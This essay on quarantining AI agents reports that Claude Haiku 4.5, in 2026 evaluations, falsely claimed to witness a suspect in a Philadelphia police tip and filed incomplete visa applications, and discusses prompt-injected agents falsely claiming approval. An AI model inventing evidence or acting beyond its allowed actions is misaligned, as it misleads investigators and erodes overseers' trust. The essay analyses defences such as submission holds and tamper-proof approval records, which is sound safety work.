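A security company asks a research agent to analyse a new malicious skill. The agent downloads the skill, and the company's antivirus software flags it. The file is certainly dangerous, and it would be alarming for almost any other agent to download it.

There is no reason to quarantine an agent for downloading a malicious file if a person assigned the task beforehand and the file went into an isolated environment without real credentials. In that case, an antivirus alarm means the agent obtained what the company asked for. The agent's own explanation isn't enough to establish that the task was approved, because an agent misled by a prompt injection could give the same one. The approval has to come from a record that the agent can't edit.

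Quarantine is justified if the malware can reach anything outside the test environment, even when the agent followed its instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A team should therefore confirm that the environment is sealed before running the malware. If it later discovers a connection, it should isolate the environment at once and replace any credentials within reach.

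### A security skill flagged for the phrases it blocks

Suppose a company approved a security skill months ago that, like the one described earlier, quotes an attacker's phrases as warning signs. After an update, the company's scanner flags the phrases during a routine rescan and rates the finding high.

The skill should stay in service while someone reviews the finding, because its files haven't changed and the agent's records show no forbidden actions. Suspending it would also remove a defence, so a false alarm could make the agent less safe. Once the reviewer has read the whole skill, the company can record an exception for that rule and that exact version.

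The same alarm about a new version would justify keeping the old version in use until the review ended. If the records showed that the agent had obeyed one of the quoted phrases, the team should suspend the skill everywhere, whatever its author intended.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the model itself is at fault. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

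The model may have broken a rule when it submitted false evidence in a murder case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". False evidence is arguably destructive, but the model evidently did not apply the rule that way, so the instructions should have mentioned form submissions explicitly.

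There was no malicious skill to suspend, and isolating one agent would have achieved little because any other agent with the same model and instructions could have done the same. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with "minimal real-world impact" in the cases found so far. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the company's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department.

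The right response to such a fault is to block the action for every agent that uses the same model and is able to take that action. In this case, all forms addressed to outside organisations should be held until a person approves them. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That was reasonable for tests, since no customer was waiting for the results. A company that used the same model for billing would not need to stop its billing agents if their network settings already blocked access to public forms.

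Faster quarantine would have made little difference in this case, because most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's classifier for escapes might not have caught the tip, since the task required the model to be on the live web. A hold on submissions to outside forms would have caught it before it was sent.

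Restoring an agent after a fault like this also differs from restoring one after a theft, because new credentials and a clean copy of its memory bring back the same model with the same tendency. The permissions or the model have to change first. Anthropic says it is modifying its training. Shutting the agent down would not have withdrawn the tip, which sat in the police site's records, marked as spam, until Anthropic told the department to look for it.
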